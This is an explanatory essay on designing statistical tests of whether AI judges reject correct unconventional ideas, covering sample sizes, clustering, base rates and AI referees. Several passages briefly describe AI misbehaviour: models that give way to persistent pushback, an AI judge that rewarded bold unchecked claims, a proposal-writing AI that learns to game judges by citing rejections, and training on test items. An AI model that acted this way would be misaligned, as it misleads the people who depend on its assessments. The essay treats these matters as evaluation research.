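Forty ideas per group are enough to tell these two judges apart, because one clearly changed its strictness and the other clearly lost sensitivity. But the evidence that Judge A separates right from wrong "about equally well" in both groups is weak, and its true sensitivity could be much lower for unconventional ideas. Differences in d' have twice the standard error of differences in c, so a small test will detect a change in strictness more easily than an equal change in sensitivity. A tester who reports "no significant change" in d' should also report the interval, or readers will take the result as proof that nothing changed.

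### How many ideas the test needs

Before collecting ideas, a tester can work out how many would be enough to detect a given gap. To detect a true difference between acceptance rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × ( p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) ) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

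| Right conventional ideas accepted | Right unconventional ideas accepted | Ideas needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 52 |
| 80% | 60% | 79 |
| 80% | 65% | 136 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |

With 40 ideas per group, a test of a judge like A would find a significant gap about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 42 percent with 20 per group.

Statistically significant results from small tests also tend to exaggerate the effect. With 20 ideas per group, a gap has to be around 28 points to be significant. If a judge's true resistance is 15 points, every significant result in the expected direction will be nearly double that or more. Published estimates will therefore be too high if people publish only the striking results.

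Collecting nearly 300 correct unconventional ideas, each with a documented rejection and a panel of historians, is probably not feasible. A realistic test can detect large resistance but will usually miss a 10-point effect, even though 10 points could mean many lost ideas if one model screens a whole field.

### More answers do not make more ideas

A tester who runs one item a hundred times learns quite precisely how a model treats that item, but nothing about how it treats the others.

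Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty into two parts:

variance of the average score = ( variance between items + variance between runs / K ) / n

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of runs on each. More runs shrink only the second part. In Miller's illustration, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across items, which makes the variance between items 1/12 and the variance between runs 1/6. The standard errors are then:

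| Design | Answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items, 1 run each | 40 | 7.9 |
| 40 items, 5 runs each | 200 | 5.4 |
| 40 items, 100 runs each | 4,000 | 4.6 |
| 160 items, 1 run each | 160 | 4.0 |

Treating the 4,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.8 points, nearly six times too small. Having ten people judge one item is also not equivalent to having ten items.

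Repetition may help even less with real models than Miller's illustration suggests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that, on programming problems, the measured variance between runs was typically 0.28 times the variance between problems. At that ratio, endless repetition would cut the total variance by only 22 percent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget mainly for new questions.

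Repetition is still worth some money here because historical items are so expensive. The formula in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* makes five runs per item the best choice when a new item costs about 88 times as much as a model's answer. An item that takes historians several days costs far more than that, so the formula would give many more runs, but the extra runs would achieve very little. Once the tester has used every available item, they would do better to spend the remaining budget on different wordings of the items and prompts, which can reveal errors that repetition doesn't remove.

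Some testers set a model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to zero so that it always gives the same answer. Miller advises against this. A model that accepts an idea in 60 percent of runs would then accept it every time, and one that accepts it in 40 percent would never accept it. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between items, which triples in one of Miller's examples. The model may also behave differently at zero than it does when institutions use it.

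### Several claims from one episode

Splitting continental drift into separate claims makes the labels more accurate, but the claims are not independent items. A judge who distrusts Wegener's fossil evidence will probably distrust several claims that rest on it, and one who recognises the episode will recognise all of them. The same idea at two dates, such as polywater in 1966 and in 1969, does not give two independent items either.

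The usual measure of the loss is the design effect. If each episode supplies m claims, and ρ is the correlation between a judge's results on two claims from the same episode, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

number of independent items that the set is worth = number of claims / design effect

Suppose the 40 right unconventional ideas come from ten episodes with four claims each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 2.5, so the 40 claims give as much information as 16 independent ones. The interval for Judge A's 55 percent widens from 40–69 percent to about 32–76 percent. If ρ were 0.05, the 40 claims would give as much information as about 35 independent ones.

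Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on real AI results. One set consisted of school arithmetic problems made by changing the details in shared templates. When a small model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to another. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. ρ was about 0.74 for the arithmetic templates, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Nobody has measured ρ for historical ideas, but it could well be closer to the arithmetic figure when the claims rest on the same evidence.

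A common fix is to use "clustered" standard errors, which allow for related items. Miller found that they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on one reading test with many questions per passage. But they need a fair number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that they still gave intervals that were too narrow for small sets, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable ones. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from other results first. For the programming tasks, results from ten earlier AI systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others fairly well. A tester could similarly estimate ρ by running several older models on the historical items before testing the judge of interest.

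The simplest protection is to choose one claim per episode for the main analysis before anyone sees the judges' answers. The other claims can be used to study which part of an idea judges reject.

### Comparing the same items

Two judges are easier to compare when they see the same ideas, because both will tend to find the same ideas hard. Judge A accepted 22 of the 40 right unconventional ideas. Suppose another judge accepts 30 of them. If the two had judged separate sets of 40, the difference could be chance (p = 0.06). But suppose the new judge accepted nine ideas that Judge A rejected, and rejected only one that Judge A accepted. Two equally lenient judges would split ten disagreements at least that unevenly only about 2 percent of the time.

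Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between judges more when their scores correlate more strongly. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, it halves the variance. Miller gives a reduction of a third in this case, which appears to be an arithmetic error, because subtracting twice the covariance (2 × 1/24) from 1/6 leaves 1/12, not 1/9. The same error affects Miller's suggestion that new benchmarks need at least 1,000 questions. With the corrected variance, detecting a 3-point difference in Miller's example would take about 730 questions.

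Resistance is harder to measure this way, because a conventional idea and an unconventional one are never the same item. Matching them by field, date and difficulty helps somewhat. If a judge's verdicts on matched ideas correlate at 0.2, detecting Judge A's gap takes about 42 pairs instead of 52 ideas per group. Showing the same idea with two different statements of expert opinion gives a much closer match, but it measures only deference to stated opinion, which is one part of resistance.

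### Using probabilities

Probabilities reveal differences that accept-or-reject verdicts hide. They also let the tester check an assumption behind d', that right ideas vary as much in how convincing they are as wrong ones do. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the tester cannot check this with simple yes-or-no answers.

The usual formula for d' assumes that right and wrong ideas vary equally in how convincing they seem to the judge. That may well be false here, because some vindicated ideas had excellent early evidence and others had almost none. Suppose right ideas are one unit more convincing on average and have a standard deviation of 1.5 units, where a unit is the standard deviation among wrong ideas. A judge that accepts any idea more than 0.5 units above the average wrong idea would have a d' of 0.83. Raising that threshold to 1.5 units would raise d' to 1.17, even though the judge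 would be no better at telling right ideas from wrong ones.

If the judge gives probabilities, the tester can try every possible bar. Counting ideas above 10 percent as accepted gives one pair of values for H and F, and counting those above 20 percent gives another. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) calls each confidence level a virtual criterion. The pairs trace a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right idea gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC measures sensitivity without assuming a bell curve.

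The tester can also compare each of the judge's probabilities with the historians' median estimate for that date. If the historians say 45 percent for continental drift in 1930 and the judge says 25, the gap is −20 points. If the gaps average −18 points for unconventional ideas and −4 for conventional ones, the judge undervalues unconventional ideas by 14 points more than conventional ones. Weaker evidence for the unconventional ideas can't easily explain this difference, since the historians already took the evidence into account in their estimates.

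This comparison can include the ideas that were wrong, because they also have estimates, so 160 items provide 80 on each side. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, a test of that size would detect an average difference of about 9 points 80 percent of the time. If one historian in every field made errors in the estimates, such as crediting all the unconventional ideas with too much evidence, every judge would appear to resist those ideas. Averaging the gaps also gives a fall from 50 to 42 percent the same weight as a fall from 10 to 2 percent, though the second changes the odds much more. Repeating the calculation with log odds would show whether this affects the result.

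### Pooling across fields

With 40 ideas spread over six fields, each field has only six or seven, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge is worse in geology than in medicine. Suppose a judge rejects 45 percent of the correct unconventional ideas overall and five of the six in geology. The 83 percent rate for geology is too uncertain to use, but ignoring the difference could hide a real weakness.

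A multilevel model treats the fields as related and gives each one an estimate between its own rate and the overall rate. The estimate is closer to the overall rate when the field has few ideas or the fields differ little. If the overall rate counts for as much as ten extra ideas, the estimate for geology becomes (5 + 4.5) / (6 + 10), or 59 percent.

The same kind of model can estimate d' and c. As *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* notes, the standard signal detection model is equivalent to a probit regression, a common way to model yes-or-no outcomes. For this test it would be

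z(chance of acceptance) = −c + d'R − aU + bRU

R is +½ for a right idea and −½ for a wrong one, and U is 1 for an unconventional idea and 0 for a conventional one. The values of c and d' are for conventional ideas. The coefficient a is how much higher the judge sets its bar for unconventional ideas, and b is how much its sensitivity changes for them. For Judge A, a is 0.70 and b is −0.04, while for Judge B, a is 0 and b is −1.43. The tester can then add terms for the field, the episode, the item and the human judge, so that one very difficult episode or one very harsh human judge does not distort the result.

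In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend this family of models for AI benchmarks, partly because the models also estimate each item's difficulty. NIST, the US standards institute that published the report, says these models must be well specified. With few items, the result can depend on the tester's assumptions about how much fields differ. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues for formally checking such models before choosing between them. For the historical test, it would be sensible to publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and show how those estimates change under a weaker and a stronger pull.

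Statisticians disagree about whether small AI studies should use Bayesian methods throughout. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) acknowledges that these methods have advantages in such studies but chooses conventional ones. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods for anything more complicated than a single rate, because they were as accurate as claimed in simulations where the alternatives failed. Bowyer and colleagues' case seems stronger for a test with four groups, related claims and a score such as d'.

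### A plan registered in advance

The tester has to choose which prompts to use, which recognised items to drop and which fields to combine. Three prompts and four types of label already allow 12 separate tests for resistance. If a judge had no resistance and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level.

The tester should therefore register a dated plan in public before any judge sees the items. The plan should fix:

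1. The main result, for example the coefficient a under the neutral prompt, with one claim per episode.
2. The number of items in each group and the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect.
3. The rules for excluding recognised items, which can inflate d', and judges who fail the competence check.
4. The correction for perfect scores, the method for intervals and the full statistical model.
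5. The other comparisons that the tester intends to report, whatever they show.

A good way to check the plan is to simulate several hundred sets of answers from a judge whose resistance to unconventional ideas is known, run the planned analysis on each set, and count how often it recovers that level of resistance. This takes an afternoon and can show that the test has too few items before anyone hires a historian.

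The published results should give the acceptance counts for all four groups as well as the summary scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why a reliability coefficient can't replace those counts. A common coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for an AI judge's verdicts on a set of short answers and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. It mostly reflected how varied the answers were. The error rates were much more informative, since the judge credited 10.4 percent of the points missing from the answers and overlooked only 0.1 percent of those present.

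### What twenty items can show

A test with 20 items has only five in each of the four groups. If a judge accepts four of the five correct conventional ideas, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from 38 to 96 percent, so wide that the test could hardly measure resistance to unconventional ideas.

Twenty vindicated ideas are enough to identify a judge with an extreme false rejection rate. If a judge dismisses 18 of them, its false rejection rate for ideas of this kind is probably between 70 and 97 percent. That would be worth knowing about a model that screens grant proposals, even if it dismissed conventional ideas just as often. With 20 conventional ideas as well, a test could usually detect a gap as large as 80 percent acceptance for conventional ideas and 40 percent for vindicated ones.

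A small set is most useful for experiments that change one thing about each item. Chen and colleagues had only 19 restaurant tasks, but they showed every model each task at four levels of detail about how the assistant had supposedly checked its choice. Each increase in detail multiplied the odds of wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation by 1.44, with an interval from 1.28 to 1.63. The estimate stayed between 1.40 and 1.49 whichever task they left out, so no single task was responsible for the effect. This is good evidence about those tasks and models, but the result could be different for scientific ideas.

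A tester could vary the stated expert opinion on 20 correct unconventional ideas. Suppose a model's usual verdict changes from acceptance to rejection on seven ideas when the experts are hostile, and never from rejection to acceptance. If expert opinion made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur only once in 64 tests. The tester could then read the seven cases closely and decide whether the effect is large enough to justify collecting a hundred more ideas.

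## What a score says about judging new ideas

Suppose a model scores like Judge A, rejecting 45 percent of the vindicated ideas and 20 percent of the correct conventional ones. Suppose also that an AI company wants to know how the model would treat new arguments about alignment, many of them written by other AI models. Those arguments differ from the test's items in at least five ways.

| | Geology paper from the 1960s | New conceptual argument by an AI |
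|---|---|---|
| Field | Magnetic stripes in the sea floor | What would make an AI system an agent |
| Style | A scientist's prose, rewritten plainly for the test | Fluent and often confident |
| Volume | A few papers a year on the question | Possibly thousands a week |
| What the judge knows | Textbook geology | No settled body of knowledge |
| Later verdict | Surveys confirmed the stripes by 1966 | Perhaps none, ever |

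A tester can study most of these differences by changing the test. To see whether volume matters, the tester can show the judge some items one at a time and others in batches of 50. To see whether style matters, the tester can have an AI model write a second version of each item in the model's usual style. The tester can already use the conventional items to check whether the judge knows the field.

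New ideas don't have a verdict yet, and the test can't reproduce this because every idea in it already has one. The closest substitutes are old conceptual disputes that a proof later settled, such as the one over Cantor's infinities, but they are imperfect.

### Whether scores carry over

To check whether scores hold across fields, a tester could run 15 models on items from geology and physics, then on items from medicine, and see whether the same models are the most resistant both times. The tester could check periods the same way, using items from before and after 1950. Nobody appears to have done this for resistance, but two studies of specially trained judges suggest how far skill carries over.

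Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict from a short research pitch which of four journal tiers had published the work. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The best model trained on management papers was right 59 percent of the time in management but only 32 percent in seven other social sciences. A larger model, GPT-4.1, fell from 55 to 38 percent.

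The age of the training data also mattered. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 was right about 47 percent of the time on papers published after June 2025, compared with 58 percent for one trained on recent papers. The older model rated about 50 percent more papers "exceptional" than it should have, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards at the journals. The accuracy gap may be partly because the older training set was also a quarter smaller.

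The citation-trained judges of Tong and colleagues generalized better to new fields. Training one 30-billion-parameter model only on computer science raised its accuracy on physics papers from 64 to 71 percent, while training it on all fields raised it to 81. Another model of similar size reached about 79 percent on physics with either kind of training. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026), which reviews earlier work, also reports that the performance of AI assessment varies with the task, the discipline and the material the model reads.

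These judges predicted journal tiers and citations, so their results are weak evidence about resistance. A habit of siding with experts might carry over between fields more easily than knowledge of a field does, but this is a guess. Checking it would take many ideas. With 20 ideas per group in each field, a resistance score has a standard error of about 14 points. Even if the models' true scores were identical in both fields, with a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the measured correlation between fields would be only about 0.33, assuming the models' random errors are unrelated. A tester who saw that figure might wrongly conclude that resistance in one field is a poor predictor of resistance in another.

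### Why a high rate of false rejection does not call for leniency

Half of the unconventional ideas in the test are correct, which made lowering Judge A's bar for them look like a sensible remedy. Outside the test, the share is probably far smaller. Suppose it is 10 in 1,000. The table compares Judge A's current bar for unconventional ideas with the lower bar it uses for conventional ones. It also includes a judge that is better at spotting wrong ideas.

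| Judge | Right ideas accepted | Wrong ideas accepted | Right ideas passed (of 10) | Wrong ideas passed (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 55% | 25% | 5 or 6 | 248 |
| Lenient | 80% | 50% | 8 | 495 |
| More skilled | 55% | 5% | 5 or 6 | 50 |

The lenient judge passes two or three more right ideas than the strict one, along with 247 or 248 more wrong ones. Somebody would have to follow up about 100 extra ideas to find each extra right one. That is worthwhile if each follow-up takes an afternoon and a right idea could prevent a disaster, but not if each takes a year. If 100 of the 1,000 ideas were correct, it would take only 10 follow-ups to find each extra right idea. The false rejection rate is 45 percent in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to decide how strict the judge should be.

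The more skilled judge rejects as many right ideas as the strict one, but one in ten of the ideas it accepts is right, compared with about one in 45 for the strict judge. A company choosing between models should therefore look at the acceptance rates for both right and wrong ideas.

The test's even mix of right and wrong ideas can also affect the scores. A judge that notices the mix may reasonably apply looser standards during the test than in actual use. Telling every judge what share of the ideas to assume are right would reduce this problem. The tester could also repeat the test with a lower share to see how much the judge adjusts.

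### "They laughed at Galileo too"

People with rejected ideas sometimes point out that experts also rejected Galileo. A collection of vindicated ideas could seem to support their case, since it shows experts repeatedly making the same mistake.

The physicist Ted Bunn (2008), in *They laughed at Galileo*, argues that far more crazy ideas in the history of science have proved crazy than have proved right. He quotes Carl Sagan's remark that people also laughed at Bozo the Clown. The author Mario Livio told Scientific American that Galileo "was right because he was right", and that most people who speak against the mainstream are wrong.

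The argument depends on confusing two probabilities. The test estimates how often a judge rejects a correct idea, but someone whose idea was rejected wants to know how likely that idea is to be correct. The strict judge in the table rejects 4 or 5 correct ideas and about 742 wrong ones, so a rejected idea has a 0.6 percent chance of being correct, down from 1 percent before the judge saw it. Rejection by this judge is therefore slight evidence against an idea, even though the judge rejects nearly half of the correct ones.

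A list of 40 vindicated ideas also doesn't show how often rejected ideas turn out to be right. If experts rejected 80 ideas in all, the chance that a rejected idea is right would be 50 percent, but if they rejected 40,000, it would be 0.1 percent. A random sample of old submissions could be used to estimate that rate. The famous cases do show that rejection by experts doesn't prove an idea wrong.

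### Ways to avoid choosing a bar

*Scientific Disagreements*, a set of slides by the philosopher Dunja Šešelja (2026), lists three dangers of responding badly to a scientific disagreement: rejecting fruitful work too early, deciding that "anything goes", and splitting a field into fragments. She says North American geologists set inquiry back by not tolerating research on continental drift. A judge can tolerate research on an idea without believing the idea, and several practical schemes make use of this.

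The simplest remedy is to review rejected ideas again. A small random audit will find little when correct ideas are rare. The strict judge rejects about 747 ideas, and a random sample of 75 would include a correct one less than half the time. Giving every rejected idea to a second judge works better if the two judges make different mistakes.

| Rule, using the same 1,000 ideas | Right ideas passed | Wrong ideas passed |
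|---|---|---|
| One strict judge | 5.5 | 248 |
| One lenient judge | 8.0 | 495 |
| Either of two independent strict judges accepts | 8.0 | 433 |
| Both of two independent lenient judges accept | 6.4 | 248 |

Two independent strict judges find as many right ideas as one lenient judge and pass 62 fewer wrong ones. This improvement is modest, takes up to twice the work, and would almost disappear if both judges were copies of one model. Judges with different leanings, such as a model inclined to trust experts and another inclined to doubt them, might share fewer errors. The tester could check this by counting how many vindicated ideas both reject.

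A second judge should not see the first judge's reasons for rejecting an idea. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment in which an AI advised people screening ideas. When the AI gave written reasons, people followed its advice more, especially its advice to reject, but got no better at telling good advice from bad. The same advice without reasons did improve their decisions. De Freitas and colleagues also suggest having an AI write the strongest case for an idea before anyone scores it. This would help wrong ideas as well as right ones, so the test should measure its effect on both.

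A funder can also give reviewers "golden tickets", which let each of them fund one proposal per call even if the rest of the panel objects. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes these tickets, which the Villum and Volkswagen foundations use in some of their calls. A reviewer who uses the ticket before the panel meets may waste it on a proposal that would have been funded anyway, while one who waits may lose courage after hearing that everyone else dislikes the idea. Tickets limit the risk of being too lenient, since ten reviewers can add at most ten projects. They also rescue few ideas, and Feliciani expects it to take many years to collect enough cases to judge whether they work.

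### A verdict of "worth testing"

A judge can recommend testing an idea instead of accepting or rejecting it. *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021) argues that many disputes that seem to be about a theory's current success are really about whether it deserves further work. Scientists who read the evidence the same way may still disagree about what to pursue because they care about different questions. A judge who recommends a test should therefore say which question it would answer.

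Philosophers have proposed several rules for such verdicts. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) weigh an idea's possible benefits against its drawbacks, as in the netting example. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, by Fischer, discusses Larry Laudan's older rule, which is to pursue whichever line of research is solving problems fastest, even if a rival has solved more so far. This rule helps a young theory compete with an established one, but it can't be applied to a brand-new argument, which has no rate of progress yet.

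A quick check can help more than any change in how strict the judge is. Suppose the lenient judge's 503 ideas go through a check that 90 percent of right ideas and 5 percent of wrong ones pass. About 7 right ideas and 25 wrong ones remain, which is more right ideas and fewer wrong ones than on the strict judge's list. Such checks are not always available. *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that carrying out an idea gives a more direct signal than judging it in advance, but takes a lot of resources and partly measures the skill of whoever carries it out.

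Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually well. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui describes sending a journal a claimed proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for the error, because claimed solutions to this problem almost always contain one, and suggested writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Fukui did so with the help of AI coding agents and discovered a step he had never proved.

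The reviewer had relied entirely on the record of earlier attempts. Earlier attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis had failed too, so the same reasoning would have counted against the proof that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, which was verified in Lean. Advising an author to formalise a proof therefore spares the reviewer from choosing between strictness and leniency, and moves most of the work to the author. This helps only with claims that can be stated formally, and people still have to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. Most arguments about alignment can't be stated formally, although a judge could ask their authors to formalise the parts that can.

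### An AI referee that screens for agreement

Kuhle models what happens to a whole literature, rather than a single idea, when an AI both referees the papers and summarises their majority view. Each paper gives one of two answers to a question. Careful researchers work independently and are right with probability q, which is above one half. A share s of the papers repeats the AI's answer. The AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it and accepts a dissenting paper with probability r, whether or not that paper is right.

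If the AI is right, the majority is right too. If the AI is wrong, the only right papers are careful ones that disagree with it, and the referee lets through a fraction r of them. They outnumber the wrong papers when

(1 − s)qr > s + (1 − s)(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the papers that repeat the AI, and the second is the careful researchers who made the same mistake. Rearranging gives the largest share of AI-written papers that the literature can bear:

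s < 1 − 1 / (q(1 + r))

With q = 0.8, the limit is 37.5 percent when the referee accepts all dissent (r = 1) and about 17 percent when it accepts half (r = 0.5). The limit reaches zero at r = 0.25, and below that the summary repeats the AI's mistake even if no paper copies the AI. Suppose 200 papers out of 1,000 copy a wrong AI, and of the 800 careful papers, 640 are right and 160 are wrong. Without a referee, the right answer wins by 640 to 360. With r = 0.5, the referee accepts only 320 of the right papers, so the wrong answer wins by 360 to 320.

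Kuhle's remedy is to have summaries draw on unrefereed preprints, which sets r to 1. This does no harm in the model, because wrong dissent can never outvote the careful majority when the AI is right. Complete leniency is therefore best in the model, but the results for the 1,000 unconventional ideas don't show that it is best.

Much of the difference arises because Kuhle's dissenters are competent researchers. If the AI is right about 90 percent of questions and q is 0.8, then 31 percent of dissenting papers are right, compared with 1 percent of the unconventional ideas. The model also leaves out careless dissent, which AI makes easy to write. Suppose the AI is right in the example above, so that 840 papers are right and 160 are wrong, and somebody adds 900 careless dissenting papers. A summary that counts every paper would then give the wrong answer, by 1,060 to 840. A referee that rejected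 most of the wrong dissenting papers would prevent this.

The historical test could help by measuring r separately for right and wrong unconventional ideas. Judge A accepts 55 percent of the right ones and 25 percent of the wrong ones. Only the 55 percent figure belongs in Kuhle's formula, and it gives a limit of 19 percent. In a field where right unconventional ideas are rare, the judge accepts about 25 percent of all unconventional ideas, and a funder who knew only that overall rate would calculate a limit near zero.

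Because r concerns disagreement with the AI's own answer, the tester needs invented disputes or very recent results to measure it. A current model already agrees with continental drift, so accepting that idea doesn't show whether the model accepts dissent. In the test, the model gives its own answer, reads an argument against that answer, and then answers again.

Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, ran a similar test on a 1985 paper by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole. One of its propositions is false, as Toda and a co-author showed in an article published in May 2026. Toda asked four AI systems to check the proposition, and each at first judged it correct or essentially correct. When he pressed them on the flaw, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro conceded after one pointed question and constructed a valid counterexample after a few more prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 conceded after several challenges,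 and Gemini 3.5 Flash conceded only after Toda uploaded the published correction.

So all four systems eventually accepted the correct objection, though at very different speeds. But Toda raised only a sound objection to this proposition, and a model that gives way to anyone who persists would have accepted it too. Pressing a mistaken objection just as persistently would have exposed such a model. An early version of the correction had also been online since July 2025, although ChatGPT's counterexample differed from the published one.

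### Training on the test

A company whose model scores badly may train it on the test's items. If the training rewards only accepting vindicated ideas, the model can succeed by favouring any idea that sounds rebellious. Some judges already favour such ideas. In a pilot for *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an AI judge counted an idea's citations against it, as signs that it was unoriginal. The judge gave credit for novelty to a rival version that made bolder claims and had not been checked against the literature.

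Training on all four groups is safer, because the matched wrong ideas penalise a model for favouring ideas just because they are unconventional. But the model would still learn that half of all unconventional ideas are right. On the 1,000 ideas with 10 correct ones, its starting odds that an idea is right would be 99 times too high. The company could correct this by giving wrong unconventional ideas much more weight in training. It should also report results on episodes it kept out of training, since a model that has memorised the answers will improve only on the episodes it was trained on.

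If people who submit ideas learn that a judge gives extra credit to ideas that experts dismissed, they will start to mention their rejections, and an AI that writes proposals could learn to do the same without being asked. A tester can check whether a judge gives this credit by adding "three journals have rejected this argument" to half of the items in every group. The sentence is weak evidence at best that an argument is correct, so a judge that becomes more favourable on reading it has wrongly learned to favour ideas because they were rejected.

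If the items are published, later models may train on them and their answers. Even a model that has never read the original dispute could recognise an item by its wording. The tester can publish the method, the counts and a few sample items, and keep the rest private but let outside auditors inspect them. Private items also leak, because testing a company's model usually means sending the text to the company's servers. Rewording a leaked item would not hide the historical episode it describes, and well-documented episodes are scarce. Invented disputes are easier to replace, since a simulator can produce new ones for every round of testing.
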